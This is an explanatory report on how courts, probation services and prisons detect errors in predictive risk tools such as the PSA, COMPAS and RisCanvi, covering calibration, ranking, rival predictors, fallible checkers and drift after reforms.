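# How courts and public agencies detect errors in predictive algorithms when there is no comparable alternative

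## What are institutions predicting, and what counts as an error?

Courts, probation services, prisons and welfare agencies often make decisions that depend on what a person will do later. Many base these decisions partly on risk tools, which are algorithms that predict a person's future conduct for an official decision. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most tools in use worldwide rely on classical statistics, typically by giving a weight to each of a short list of facts about a person. They found only one working crime-prediction system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

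Judges use risk tools when they decide whether and how to release a defendant before trial. Probation officers use them when they advise a court or plan supervision. All the Dutch probation organisations fill in a 13-question tool called OxRec, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register (*OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, 2025). The charity network Clinks explains in *Sentencing Act 2026* that a framework due to apply in England and Wales from 1 October 2026 ties the intensity of probation supervision to risk, need and likelihood of reoffending. Prisons classify prisoners by risk, and US federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN to do this. Child protection agencies use predictions to choose which reports to investigate, and tax and benefit offices use them to choose whose papers to check for fraud.

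### One defendant, from form to judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is an American pretrial tool simple enough to calculate by hand. Montana's courts use it, and a sample report from the Montana Court Administrator's Office, *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2026), shows what a judge there receives. Its fictional defendant is 41 and is charged with trespass and first-offence theft.

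The Montana Office of the Court Administrator's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA) Work Flow* (2023) describes the process in one county. Jail staff send the booking sheet to the state office in Helena within two hours of detention. A processor there looks the defendant up in court and criminal-history databases and answers nine questions. Nobody has to interview the defendant, according to a Montana Courts fact sheet.

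Each answer earns points. The tool's developers ran a logistic regression, a standard method for relating several factors to a yes-or-no outcome, and took from it an odds ratio for each factor: how many times higher the odds of the outcome are for people who have the factor. They then rounded the ratios to make scoring easier, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). With the points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), published by the initiative that supports the tool's users, the specimen works out like this:

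| Answer on the form | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | not used | 0 |
| No other charge pending at arrest | 0 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | not used | 1 |
| No prior felony conviction | not used | 0 |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | not used |
| No prior violent conviction | not used | 0 |
| No missed hearing in the past two years | 0 | 0 |
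| No older missed hearing | 0 | not used |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | not used | 2 |
| **Total** | **1** | **3** |
| **Score on the 1–6 scale** | **2** | **3** |

Fixed cut-offs turn the totals into the scores in the last row. A separate count produces a yes-or-no flag for violence, which here is "no". That count includes the ninth question, on whether the current offence is violent. The report then attaches percentages to the scores: 90% likely to appear in court, 75% likely to stay free of arrest, and 96% likely to stay free of arrest for violence. It also suggests release at monitoring level 1, which the Montana Office of the Court Administrator describes as court reminders and a monthly criminal-record check. That suggestion comes from a grid that local officials draw up to match pairs of scores with release conditions. The judge reads all this before the first hearing and can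 decide otherwise.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* counts a missed hearing as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. The PSA's "new criminal arrest" outcome includes a citation or summons and does not require a conviction. The official tools in England and Wales predict "proven reoffending", which requires a conviction. Two tools described as predicting reoffending may therefore predict different events, and any count of their errors depends on which event the agency records.

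### Calibration and ranking

A prediction in percentages can be good or bad in two respects, and they are easy to confuse.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people it gives a 20% risk of rearrest will be rearrested. Montana's figures allow a rough check. *Missoula County Public Safety Assessment Validation Analysis* (Pugmire, 2023) covers 1,315 released defendants whose cases closed between 2019 and 2022. Of these, 335 had a score of 2 for missing court. If 90% of people with that score appear, about 34 of the 335 should have missed court, but 43 did. Chance alone would produce an excess that large roughly one time in twenty, and the defendants predate the specimen report by several years, so the excess is a reason to investigate further but doesn't establish an error.

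The AUC measures how well scores rank people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose two defendants who missed court had scores of 5 and 3, and three who appeared had scores of 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each defendant who missed court with each who appeared gives six pairs. The defendant who missed court has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In Missoula, the AUC was 0.69 for missed court dates and 0.68 for new arrests.

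A slightly larger example shows that calibration and ranking, which the AUC measures, can vary independently. A tool gives 100 people a 10% risk and another 100 a 40% risk, and 10 people in the low group and 40 in the high group reoffend. Calibration is perfect and the AUC is 0.70. If every risk is halved, to 5% and 20%, the ranking doesn't change and the AUC is still 0.70, but the tool now predicts 25 reoffences where 50 occur. Conversely, a tool that gave all 200 people a risk of 25% would be perfectly calibrated overall but couldn't tell them apart, so its AUC would be 0.5. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls the two properties "fully orthogonal" for this reason.

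When the Ministry of Justice checked its own tools for England and Wales, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, rated the predictor of reoffending involving indecent images of children "excellent" at separating higher-risk from lower-risk people. It ranked people better than any other tool they tested, but it was badly miscalibrated and underpredicted the rate of reoffending.

The PSA shows a geographical version of the problem. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, analysed 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts of New Mexico. Their appearance rates can stand beside Missoula's and beside the percentages in a sample release grid from a Californian county, the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*:

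| Score for missing court | Calaveras: percentage in the grid | Missoula: share who appeared | New Mexico: share who appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 93.1% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 85% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 81% | 80.3% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 73% | 74.9% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 69% | 59.2% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 65% | 57.7% | 48.5% |

Attendance falls with every step in every column, so the ranking is reliable, but the percentages differ from place to place. A New Mexico judge who relied on the Californian grid would expect 65 in 100 of the highest-scoring defendants to appear, but fewer than 49 did. Even within New Mexico, overall attendance was 65.0% in one of the two districts and 78.9% in the other, although the AUC for missed court dates was nearly the same (0.704 and 0.700). Somewhat higher scores in the first district explain part of that gap, probably less than half. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's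 *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* says that a place that adopts the PSA does not know its own success rate for any score until it has used the tool and analysed the results.

How much a wrong percentage matters depends on the decision. A tax office with staff for 500 audits only needs to rank returns in the right order, while a judge who would release anyone with a risk below 30% needs the percentage itself to be right. Wrong percentages are also easier to fix than wrong rankings, because an agency can rescale them against recent outcomes. But *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) shows that standard rescaling keeps people in the same order, so it doesn't improve a tool's ability to distinguish high-risk people from low-risk people.

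Published studies mostly report how well tools rank people by risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reviews with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools, and 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies of sentencing tools, and note that very few studies report calibration. The labels attached to these numbers warrant some caution, since an AUC of 0.68 for new arrests is "good" in Missoula's report and "fair" in New Mexico's, although both cite the same 2013 paper for the label. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, a systematic review, uses no such labels because the benchmarks are inconsistent.

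### Four kinds of error

When a released defendant commits a crime, people say the algorithm got it wrong. This claim can mean at least four things, which call for different remedies.

An implementation error is a difference between the tool as designed and the tool as programmed or filled in. Suppose the processor in Helena overlooked a charge already pending against the sample defendant. That answer is worth 1 point for missing court and 3 for a new arrest, so the correct scores would be 3 and 4 instead of 2 and 3. In Missoula, police rearrested 27.7% of people with an arrest score of 3 and 35.3% of those with a 4. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and requires continuing checks on accuracy. Software prevents addition mistakes, but it still scores wrong answers as entered, and a mistake in the software itself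 recurs in every case it affects.

A model can also be fitted to the wrong data or the wrong definition. The form and the code are then correct, but the weights are wrong for the people who come before the court or for the event it cares about. The PSA's developers drew on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, and being 22 or younger adds 2 points to the arrest score, enough to move almost any defendant up a full step. Yet an earlier study of Bernalillo County, which Severson and colleagues summarise, found virtually no correlation there between the age items and the outcomes. Filling in the form more carefully would not reveal this error, and correcting it requires refitting the model.

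Drift is a change after deployment, either in the people scored or in the relation between their characteristics and the outcome. It can make a tool that was accurate when an agency installed it inaccurate, even if no one changes the tool, so probation services need to revalidate their tools as patterns of offending change. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) repeats this point for England and Wales.

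The remaining possibility is that the prediction was not wrong. If a tool gives a man a 20% risk of reoffending and he reoffends, the prediction could still be correct, because it implied that one in five such people would. If he does not reoffend, that proves equally little. Ten people are hardly better than one. If the true risk is 20%, three or more of the ten will reoffend about a third of the time, so three reoffences cannot show whether the true risk is 20% or 30%. In groups of 100 people with a true risk of 20%, thirty or more would reoffend in only about one group in ninety, so an agency that saw this many reoffences would have good reason to doubt the 20% estimate.

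Whether the PSA's violence flag was wrong depends on what it is taken to predict. In New Mexico, 12.7% of flagged defendants had a new arrest for violence, against 4.7% of the others. The flag was wrong about seven times in eight if it meant that a person would be violent, but it was accurate as a sign of nearly tripled risk. The overall share of correct predictions doesn't help either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

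A single case can reveal a wrong input, such as another person's conviction listed on the form, but almost never a wrong probability. Wrong probabilities show up only across a group of cases, which someone has to assemble.

### When there is nothing to compare the tool with

The obvious way to test a prediction before the outcome is known is to compare it with a second one. A comparable alternative is another way of making the same prediction, human or machine, that is about as accurate and does not simply repeat the tool's mistakes. The civil liberties group Statewatch reports in *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily* that two of the official predictors in England and Wales use the score of an older one, OGRS3, as an input. If an OGRS3 score is based on a faulty criminal record, the error carries over into the other two, so agreement among the three is weak evidence that any of them is right.

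An institution can lack a comparable alternative because its tool predicts better than its staff. When an official disagrees with a more accurate tool, the official is more likely to be wrong, so the disagreement is weak evidence of an error in the tool. The evidence that staff predict worse is mixed, and the comparison has to be made for each tool and place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation in which a machine-learned model could have cut pretrial crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, compared with judges' actual decisions. They also describe a 2025 study in which the PSA's recommendations were wrong more often than judges deciding alone.

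Staff may also have stopped making independent judgements. A Montana judge sees the score, the percentages and the suggested conditions before deciding. The file records the decision, but not what the judge would have predicted without the report. In the English system, some scores also depend on prison staff's answers about a person's attitudes or temper control, so a member of staff who agrees with such a score may partly be agreeing with their own answers.

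One tool may also be in use everywhere, or almost everywhere. New Mexico was using the PSA in 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025, and the Dutch probation organisations share a single tool by design. Comparing two offices that use the same tool can show that one fills in the form badly or has an unusual population, but it can't reveal a mistake the tool makes in both.

An institution in this position can still gather evidence of errors. It can follow people and count outcomes, as Missoula did. It can check the code and the completed forms against the tool's design. It can run related cases through the tool and check whether the scores are consistent with each other. Under the PSA's own tables, for example, a pending charge should never lower a score. It can decide a deliberately chosen sample of cases without the tool and compare the results. It can also ask the people who were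 scored, who may be the only ones able to explain that they were in hospital when they missed the hearing recorded on the form.

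## What would a rival predictor show, and what is lost without one?

A second predictor can reveal errors before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose a probation service runs its risk tool and a rival on the same 10,000 people. Each predicts yes or no to reoffending, and they give different answers for 12% of the people. Each of those 1,200 people will either reoffend or not, so exactly one of the two predictions about each of them is wrong. The two predictors must therefore make at least 1,200 errors between them. The general rule is:

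errors of the tool + errors of the rival = disagreements + 2 × (cases where both are wrong)

The last term can't be negative, so the two error rates add up to at least the rate of disagreement. The sum doesn't show which predictor made the errors, and the tool may have made all 1,200 or none. A track record for the rival sets limits on the tool's errors. If the rival is wrong about 5% of people, or 500 here, then the tool is wrong about at least 700 and at most 1,700.

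Many tools give percentages, and similar reasoning applies to their estimates for groups. If the tool gives each of 1,000 people a 20% risk and the rival gives the same people 40%, the two estimates' errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever the group's actual rate is. Both predictors could still be well calibrated over everyone they score, because calibration pools these 1,000 people with others who got the same score from that predictor.

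A disagreement is a reason to read the file, but it doesn't prove a defect, because even correct probabilities lead to some wrong yes-or-no predictions. Without a rival, the service loses the minimum count and the list of 1,200 files to read first. It has to wait for outcomes, which took two years in the main American study below and five in the Catalan one.

Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, since two predictors that always agree could both be wrong about everyone. Some of the English tools use another tool's score, but even predictors that don't are likely to share errors if they learned from the same records. If police in one district make arrests for conduct that officers elsewhere ignore, two models fitted to those arrests will both overestimate local people's risk of offending, and comparing the models won't reveal the error.

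### Lay people and a two-variable formula

The claim that courts lack comparable alternatives is open to dispute. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use, with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. According to a published comment, *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?*, the study sampled 1,000 defendants from 7,214 in Broward County, Florida. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

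The average participant was right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. With about 20 answers for each defendant, the researchers could also pool the participants' votes. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) gives 67% for the pooled votes and 65.2% for COMPAS, and reports that the two agreed on 69.2% of defendants. Those three figures are enough to work out how far their errors overlapped:

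| | Pooled lay people right | Pooled lay people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS right** | 507 | 145 |
| **COMPAS wrong** | 163 | 185 |

The 308 disagreements imply at least 308 errors, but the two predictors made 678. The other 370 came from the 185 defendants about whom both were wrong, and comparing the predictions would not have exposed them. If the predictors' errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about only about 115 defendants. Agreement was still some evidence of accuracy, since the predictors were right 73% of the time when they agreed, compared with 65% for COMPAS overall.

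Dressel and Farid also built a formula that used two facts, age and number of previous convictions, and it performed about as well as COMPAS, which used 137. In Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*, Farid says that people, simple algorithms and complex algorithms all failed to exceed about 65% accuracy. He takes this as a hint, but not proof, that the data contain nothing more to find.

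Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each answer whether it was right, whereas a judge reads long, untidy files and may never learn the outcome. The researchers collected 32,250 predictions from 645 participants on four sets of cases, and gave feedback to a random subset of participants. In two of the sets, some participants also saw ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use.

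On the original task, the result was nearly the same: people with feedback were right 64% of the time, people without it 62%, and COMPAS 65%. In the other three sets, the algorithms were more accurate than people. Only 11% of the Broward defendants had a new arrest for violence, and on that outcome COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people with feedback 83%, and people without it 60%. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare the outcome was.

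Predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence does as well as COMPAS here, so ranking is a fairer test. In one state where 9% of people returned to prison, Lin and colleagues measured what share of those who returned each method had ranked in the riskier half. Participants with the fuller descriptions and no feedback put 58% in that half, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The state's existing tool, the LSI-R, put 74% there, and a regression model that the researchers fitted themselves put 80% there.

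So a formula using age and convictions is a comparable alternative to COMPAS for predicting any rearrest, and a clerk could calculate it by hand. Comparing the two could expose a software fault or a wrong answer among COMPAS's other items, but not a conviction recorded against the wrong person, which would distort both predictions. For rarer outcomes, unaided judgement looks like a poor rival. But neither experiment tested judges or probation officers, and officials who depart from a score in real cases know things that a short description leaves out.

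### Seventy-eight models for the same prisoners

An agency can also create rival predictors by fitting several models to its own data. Usually many of these models are equally accurate, but their predictions differ for some people, which researchers call model multiplicity. This is troubling because a prisoner's classification may then depend on which of the equally accurate models the agency happened to install.

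Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 and whose scores inform decisions on parole and prison conditions. For 17,542 releases, they identified who returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They fitted simple points-based models to the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They found 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, such as Spanish nationals and foreigners.

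Two models picked at random gave the same answer for a random person 91% of the time. Nearly 70% of people got the same answer from all 78 models. The models disagreed about the remaining 30% or so, roughly 560 people, most of whom scored close to the cut-off. The points the models gave for the same facts varied widely, so they were not just copies of one another.

It could have been much worse. Singh and Castillo prove a floor for the average agreement among any K models:

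agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] ÷ [K(K − 1)/2]

Here μ is the average number of models that misjudge a person, and δ is the fractional part of μ. If r of the K models misjudge a person, each of them disagrees with the other K − r, which makes r(K − r) disagreeing pairs. Average agreement is lowest when errors are spread evenly over everyone. The models from which the search started were wrong about 35% of people in the test year. If all 78 models had that error rate and their errors were spread evenly, about 27 would misjudge each person. Then 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 possible pairs would disagree, and average agreement would be only about 54%. With two models whose error rates sum to less than 100%, the formula reduces to the disagreement bound.

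The models' high agreement is good for consistency, but it makes errors harder to detect. If two models are each wrong about 35 people in 100 and disagree about only 9, they share about 30 of their errors, so a rival built this way would leave most of the tool's mistakes undetected. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements for the models may have increased the agreement. For example, they excluded any model in which progress in rehabilitation raised a person's score. Earlier researchers, working without such requirements, often found far more disagreement, including on the COMPAS data.

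Disagreement among the models can still guide a decision when nobody knows which model is right. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt favours the defendant. In the test year, this rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43.0% for the models the search started from. But it missed 31.1% of the people who returned, compared with 17.0% for the starting models.

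The new models also revealed a weakness in RisCanvi, which had missed 84.3% of the people who returned to prison. Its overall accuracy of 71.5% hid this because most people don't return. The researchers could detect the weakness only because they had established who returned. They had done so for 17 times as many releases as the tool's training data contained.

### What a weaker checker can do

An agency whose tool outperforms its staff may still have a second opinion from them, though a less accurate one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) analyzes how useful such a checker is. The paper is about AI models that grade newer AI models, but its mathematics applies to any readily available but fallible grader, including a person.

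Suppose the agency wants to know how often its tool is right. It has true outcomes for a small random sample of cases and the checker's verdicts for many more. It first calculates how often the checker marks the tool right in the larger set. It then uses the small sample to estimate how much the checker overstates or understates the tool's accuracy, and subtracts that bias. The result is correct on average, but its precision still depends on the small sample.

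A checker that is no more accurate than the tool it checks can at most halve the number of true outcomes an agency needs to evaluate the tool. An agency that would otherwise need 1,000 outcomes still needs at least 500, even if the checker reviews a million cases. In general, using a checker is equivalent to multiplying the number of true outcomes by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the tool being right and the checker considering it right. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half when the checker is no more accurate than the tool, so the factor is at most two.

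The gain is small because a checker is often wrong when it disputes a prediction. If a tool and a checker are each right in 80 of 100 cases and are never wrong about the same person, the checker disputes 40 predictions and is mistaken in 20 of them. This gives a ρ² of 0.375, so the agency needs 625 outcomes instead of 1,000. Real checkers share errors with the tool, which reduces the gain further. For COMPAS and the pooled lay people in Broward County, ρ² is only 0.064, so the agency would still need about 936 outcomes.

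The theorem assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong and that the checker agrees with the truth at least half the time. It also assumes that the agency draws its cases at random, which is hard when outcomes exist only for people whom a court released. The limit applies to estimates that are correct on average and that treat the checker as a black box. A checker can save more if it makes fewer mistakes than the tool. With half as many mistakes, the ceiling rises from two to four. A checker could be more accurate than the tool where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as when a clerk compares a form with a court record, but predicting a person's conduct is no easier the second time.

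A weaker checker can mislead an agency that is choosing between tools. Suppose the old tool predicts correctly for 70 of 100 people. One candidate to replace it is correct for the same 70 and 5 more, and a second is correct for the same 70 and 10 more. If the predictions are yes-or-no, the first candidate agrees with the old tool on 95 people and the second on 90. An agency that scored the candidates by their agreement with the old tool would choose the first, which is less accurate.

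The small sample of true outcomes also limits a pass-or-fail test. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sample to measure how often a checker catches real errors and how often it raises false alarms, then applies the checker to many more cases. Suppose an agency will accept a tool that is wrong less than 25% of the time, and its checker disputes 80% of wrong predictions and 10% of right ones. The checker would dispute 27.5% of predictions from a tool at the limit (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%). But if the agency estimated the checker's two rates from only 100 known outcomes, it needs a safety margin. To keep the chance of passing a bad tool at about 5%, the paper's formula requires disputes in fewer than about 22% of 10,000 further cases, which corresponds to a tool that is wrong about 17% of the time. Testing the tool directly on the 100 known outcomes would require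 an error rate below about 18%, so the 10,000 extra checks gain nothing in this example. The paper proves that its method beats direct testing only when the checker is good enough.

### Alarms that need no outcomes

Comparing two predictors can sometimes show that an accuracy claim is false, even without data on outcomes. If two tools are each 95% accurate for the same group, they can disagree about at most 10% of its members. If two suppliers advertise that accuracy but their tools disagree about 12%, at least one of the claims is false for that group.

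*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this logic to AI systems that grade other AI systems, and it applies equally well to risk tools. Suppose an agency requires a tool to be right about at least 70% of the people who will reoffend and at least 70% of those who won't. Among the same 100 people, one tool predicts that 60 will reoffend and another predicts that 10 will. The first tool clears only 40 people, so it can meet the standard only if at least 43 of the 100 reoffend. The second flags only 10, so it can meet the standard only if at most 14 do. Both conditions can't be true, so at least one tool must fall short, however many people reoffend.

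This alarm is never false if the arithmetic covers every possible set of outcomes. Corrada-Emmanuel's own demonstration doesn't meet that condition. Two graders had each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, marking the first answer better, the second better, or a tie. The paper concludes that they could not both be more than 50% accurate on all three kinds of pair, but given the published counts, they could be if the correct marks were 7 for the first answer, 13 for the second and 5 ties.

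Even a correct alarm doesn't identify which predictor has failed, and there is no alarm when all the predictors make the same mistake. Estimating each predictor's accuracy from their agreement requires further assumptions about how their errors are related.

### Michigan's changeover

When an agency replaces a tool, it briefly has a rival predictor, because it has two ways of scoring the same people. On 1 December 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections began a pilot at selected men's prisons of a new system for assigning security levels. The department holds about 32,000 people, and their levels determine how freely they can move and which activities they can join. The department developed the system with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation. Julia Dressel, of the COMPAS study, has also worked there, according to Chicago Booth.

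The department expects the system to predict future violence about 30% more accurately, according to the announcement in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the announcement doesn't explain how the department calculated the figure. If it means 30% fewer errors, the share of prisoners misclassified would fall from, say, 20% to 14%. If it means a 30% higher AUC, an old AUC of 0.65 would rise to an exceptional 0.85, but if it means a 30% larger margin over guessing, the same AUC would rise to a modest 0.70. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes the 30% as a target for reducing the risk of violence itself, which is a different claim because a prison could predict violence better without preventing any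 of it.

The department can use the pilot to test its claim. Staff could score every prisoner in the pilot under both systems, list those the systems place at different security levels, and follow what happens to them. If the new system is better, the old one is a weaker check on it, so the department will still need many recorded outcomes. It will also need to interpret them carefully, because the security level itself affects a prisoner's opportunities for violence.

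Comparing the two systems would not reveal outdated entries in prisoners' files if both systems used them. A prisoners' advocate told the Daily Press about a man who missed parole because his file still linked him to a gang he had left years earlier.

The announcement does not specify whether staff will keep scoring prisoners under the old system during the pilot. If they stop, the department can later reconstruct the old scores only for prisoners whose files still contain every answer the old system needed.

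## How do changes in behaviour and surroundings make a working tool wrong?

A risk tool's weights reflect how often people with certain characteristics missed court or were arrested again in the years its developers studied. The weights stay fixed until someone refits them, even if police change whom they arrest, legislators rewrite the bail law or courts start texting people reminders of their hearings. Any of these changes can make the tool's predictions less accurate, which is called drift.

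### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for the facts a tool uses about a person, such as age and earlier convictions. Let y stand for the outcome, with y = 1 for someone who misses court and y = 0 for someone who attends. Drift can affect who the tool scores, written P(x), how common the outcome is, written P(y), and what the characteristics imply about the outcome, written P(y given x). One equation connects them:

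P(y = 1) = sum over every x of P(x) × P(y = 1 given x)

So the overall rate of missed court dates can't change unless the mix of people changes or some kinds of people start behaving differently.

New York State's bail reform of January 2020 changed who came under pretrial supervision. Vera Institute of Justice's *A Year of Unprecedented Change* reports that admissions in three counties fell by more than a third immediately afterwards. Such a change in P(x) need not make any prediction wrong, but it can alter the AUC. The tool in the earlier example correctly gives 100 people a 10% risk and another 100 a 40% risk, and its AUC is 0.70. If police then start issuing tickets for minor offences and 80 of the low-risk people never reach the court, the AUC for the remaining 120 falls to 0.59, although every predicted risk is still correct.

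Points tables are more fragile because one score covers people with different risks. If half the people with a score of 3 have a 20% risk of missing court and the other half have a 40% risk, 30% of the whole group will miss court. If the lower-risk people later make up only a fifth of the group, the rate for that score rises to 36%, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

Statisticians usually reserve "a change in P(y)" for a case in which the outcome becomes more or less common, but the people who miss court look the same as before, and so do the people who attend. A court that moves its hearings to video might see this. The correct adjustment is then the same for everyone when it is expressed in odds:

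new odds = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

If missed dates fall from 20% to 10% overall, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.11, and everyone's odds fall to 0.44 times their previous value. A 40% risk becomes 23% and a 10% risk becomes 5%. The AUC doesn't change, and the same correction fixes every score.

A change in P(y given x) can be harder to repair. Suppose an old missed hearing used to be a strong sign that a defendant would miss another one. Once the court sends reminders, people who had forgotten their hearings start to attend, so an old missed hearing becomes a weaker sign. Other entries on the form, such as a pending charge, may predict as well as before. The tool's points are then out of proportion to each other, and no single correction fixes them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that affect their own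 outcomes, calls a change in P(y given x) concept shift and a change in P(x) alone covariate shift.

### What reminders do to a score

Suppose 30% of people with a certain score missed court when the developers built the tool. The court then introduces reminders and the share falls to 20%, but the tool still assigns these people a 30% risk, overstating it by half. If the risk were still 30%, a group of 100 people would have 20 or fewer missed dates only about one time in 60, so an agency that counted outcomes would have good reason to suspect a change.

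An agency that monitored only the AUC would see almost no change. Suppose there is a second group of 100 people with a score of 15%, and reminders reduce their rate by the same proportion, to 10%. The AUC falls only from 0.61 to 0.60, but the tool predicts 45 missed court dates and 30 occur. A judge who orders supervision for anyone with a score above 25% would keep supervising the whole first group, even though their real risk is now below 25%.

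The ranking stays correct here only because reminders lower both groups' rates by the same proportion. If the higher-risk group consisted mostly of forgetful people, its rate might fall to 12%, while the other group's rate fell only to 14%. The tool would then rank the two groups in the wrong order.

New York's reform required courts to remind people of their hearings. According to the Vera Institute of Justice (2023), a research and advocacy organisation, the share of people in New York City who missed court fell from 15% in 2019 to 9% in 2021. A tool whose average prediction was right in 2019 would have overstated the risk by two-thirds in 2021. In the rest of the state, under the same law, the rate went from 17% to 19% and then to 18%.

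These figures do not isolate the effect of reminders, because the reform also changed which defendants judges released, and the pandemic moved court appearances to video in March 2020. Both changes also affected the rest of the state, so the contrast suggests that how the law was applied locally mattered a good deal.

### Zombie predictions

John Logan Koepke and David Robinson described this problem before New York's reform, in the law review article *Danger Ahead* (2018). They argued that tools fitted to data from before a bail reform would make "zombie predictions". The reform would reduce some risks, for example by providing reminders or support, but the tools would still predict the earlier, higher risks. Judges would see inflated percentages and might detain people whom the reform had made safe to release.

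New York City is a good place to test the argument. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which scores people before their first hearing, says two research teams developed its current tool from more than 1.6 million arrests made between 2009 and 2015. The city introduced the tool in November 2019, weeks before the new law ended bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Judges see an estimated appearance rate as well as a recommendation, so they would see any outdated percentage directly.

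The agency later validated the tool again in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025). The Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), a research centre, compares two validations, one on cases from 2014 and one on cases from 2022 and 2023, and reports that both confirmed that the tool effectively predicts whether people return to court.

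This counts against any claim that reform makes old data useless. The characteristics that distinguished reliable from unreliable defendants in 2014 still did so eight years later, after a new law and a pandemic. But Koepke and Robinson's argument is mainly about percentages, and a tool can remain predictive while all its percentages are too high, as the reminders example shows. Testing their argument requires comparing the appearance rate printed for each score with the rate that followed.

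There could be zombie predictions outside New York City despite the flat rate there. Suppose a court releases 900 people with a 15% risk of missing a hearing and 100 with a 40% risk, so that 17.5% miss one. A reform then cuts everyone's risk by a fifth, to 12% and 32%, and the court releases 300 of the higher-risk people instead of 100. The overall rate falls only slightly, to 17.0%, but a tool that still uses the old percentages overstates each person's risk by a quarter.

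A tool can also understate risk, as the percentages in the Californian release grid did in New Mexico. This example compares places rather than years, but it shows why a reform alone does not justify lowering a tool's risk estimates. The correction depends on whether defendants received the promised help and how many more of them the court released.

### Changes outside the institution

When the pandemic began, the misdemeanour share of new supervision cases dropped by more than 30% in the New York counties that the Vera Institute of Justice studied, and then returned to its earlier level. Admissions to supervision also fell, briefly in three of the counties and for longer in Erie County. An agency that refitted its tool to cases from the spring of 2020 would have fitted it to a mix of cases that soon changed.

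Changes in policing and charging can alter the recorded outcome even when people's conduct stays the same. Suppose 30 of every 100 people with a certain score used to be arrested again, 6 of them only for drug possession. If police stop making arrests for possession, the number falls to 24. The tool still predicts 30, so it overstates the risk of arrest by a quarter. If a new offence is created, conduct that did not previously lead to arrest starts to do so, and the tool underestimates the risk.

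Changes in the law can also change what answers on the form mean, such as the PSA's answer about prior misdemeanour convictions. After a state decriminalises an offence, a man of 40 may still have a conviction for it, while a man of 22 who did the same thing has none. Their scores differ because of when they acted.

### Changes inside the institution

Institutions also change their own records. The PSA counts a missed hearing as a failure to appear only if a judge issues a warrant. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants miss a hearing and judges issue warrants for 24 of them. If judges become more lenient and issue only 15, recorded failures to appear fall by more than a third, even though 30 defendants still miss a hearing. The missed hearings without warrants also add no points to those defendants' scores if police arrest them again.

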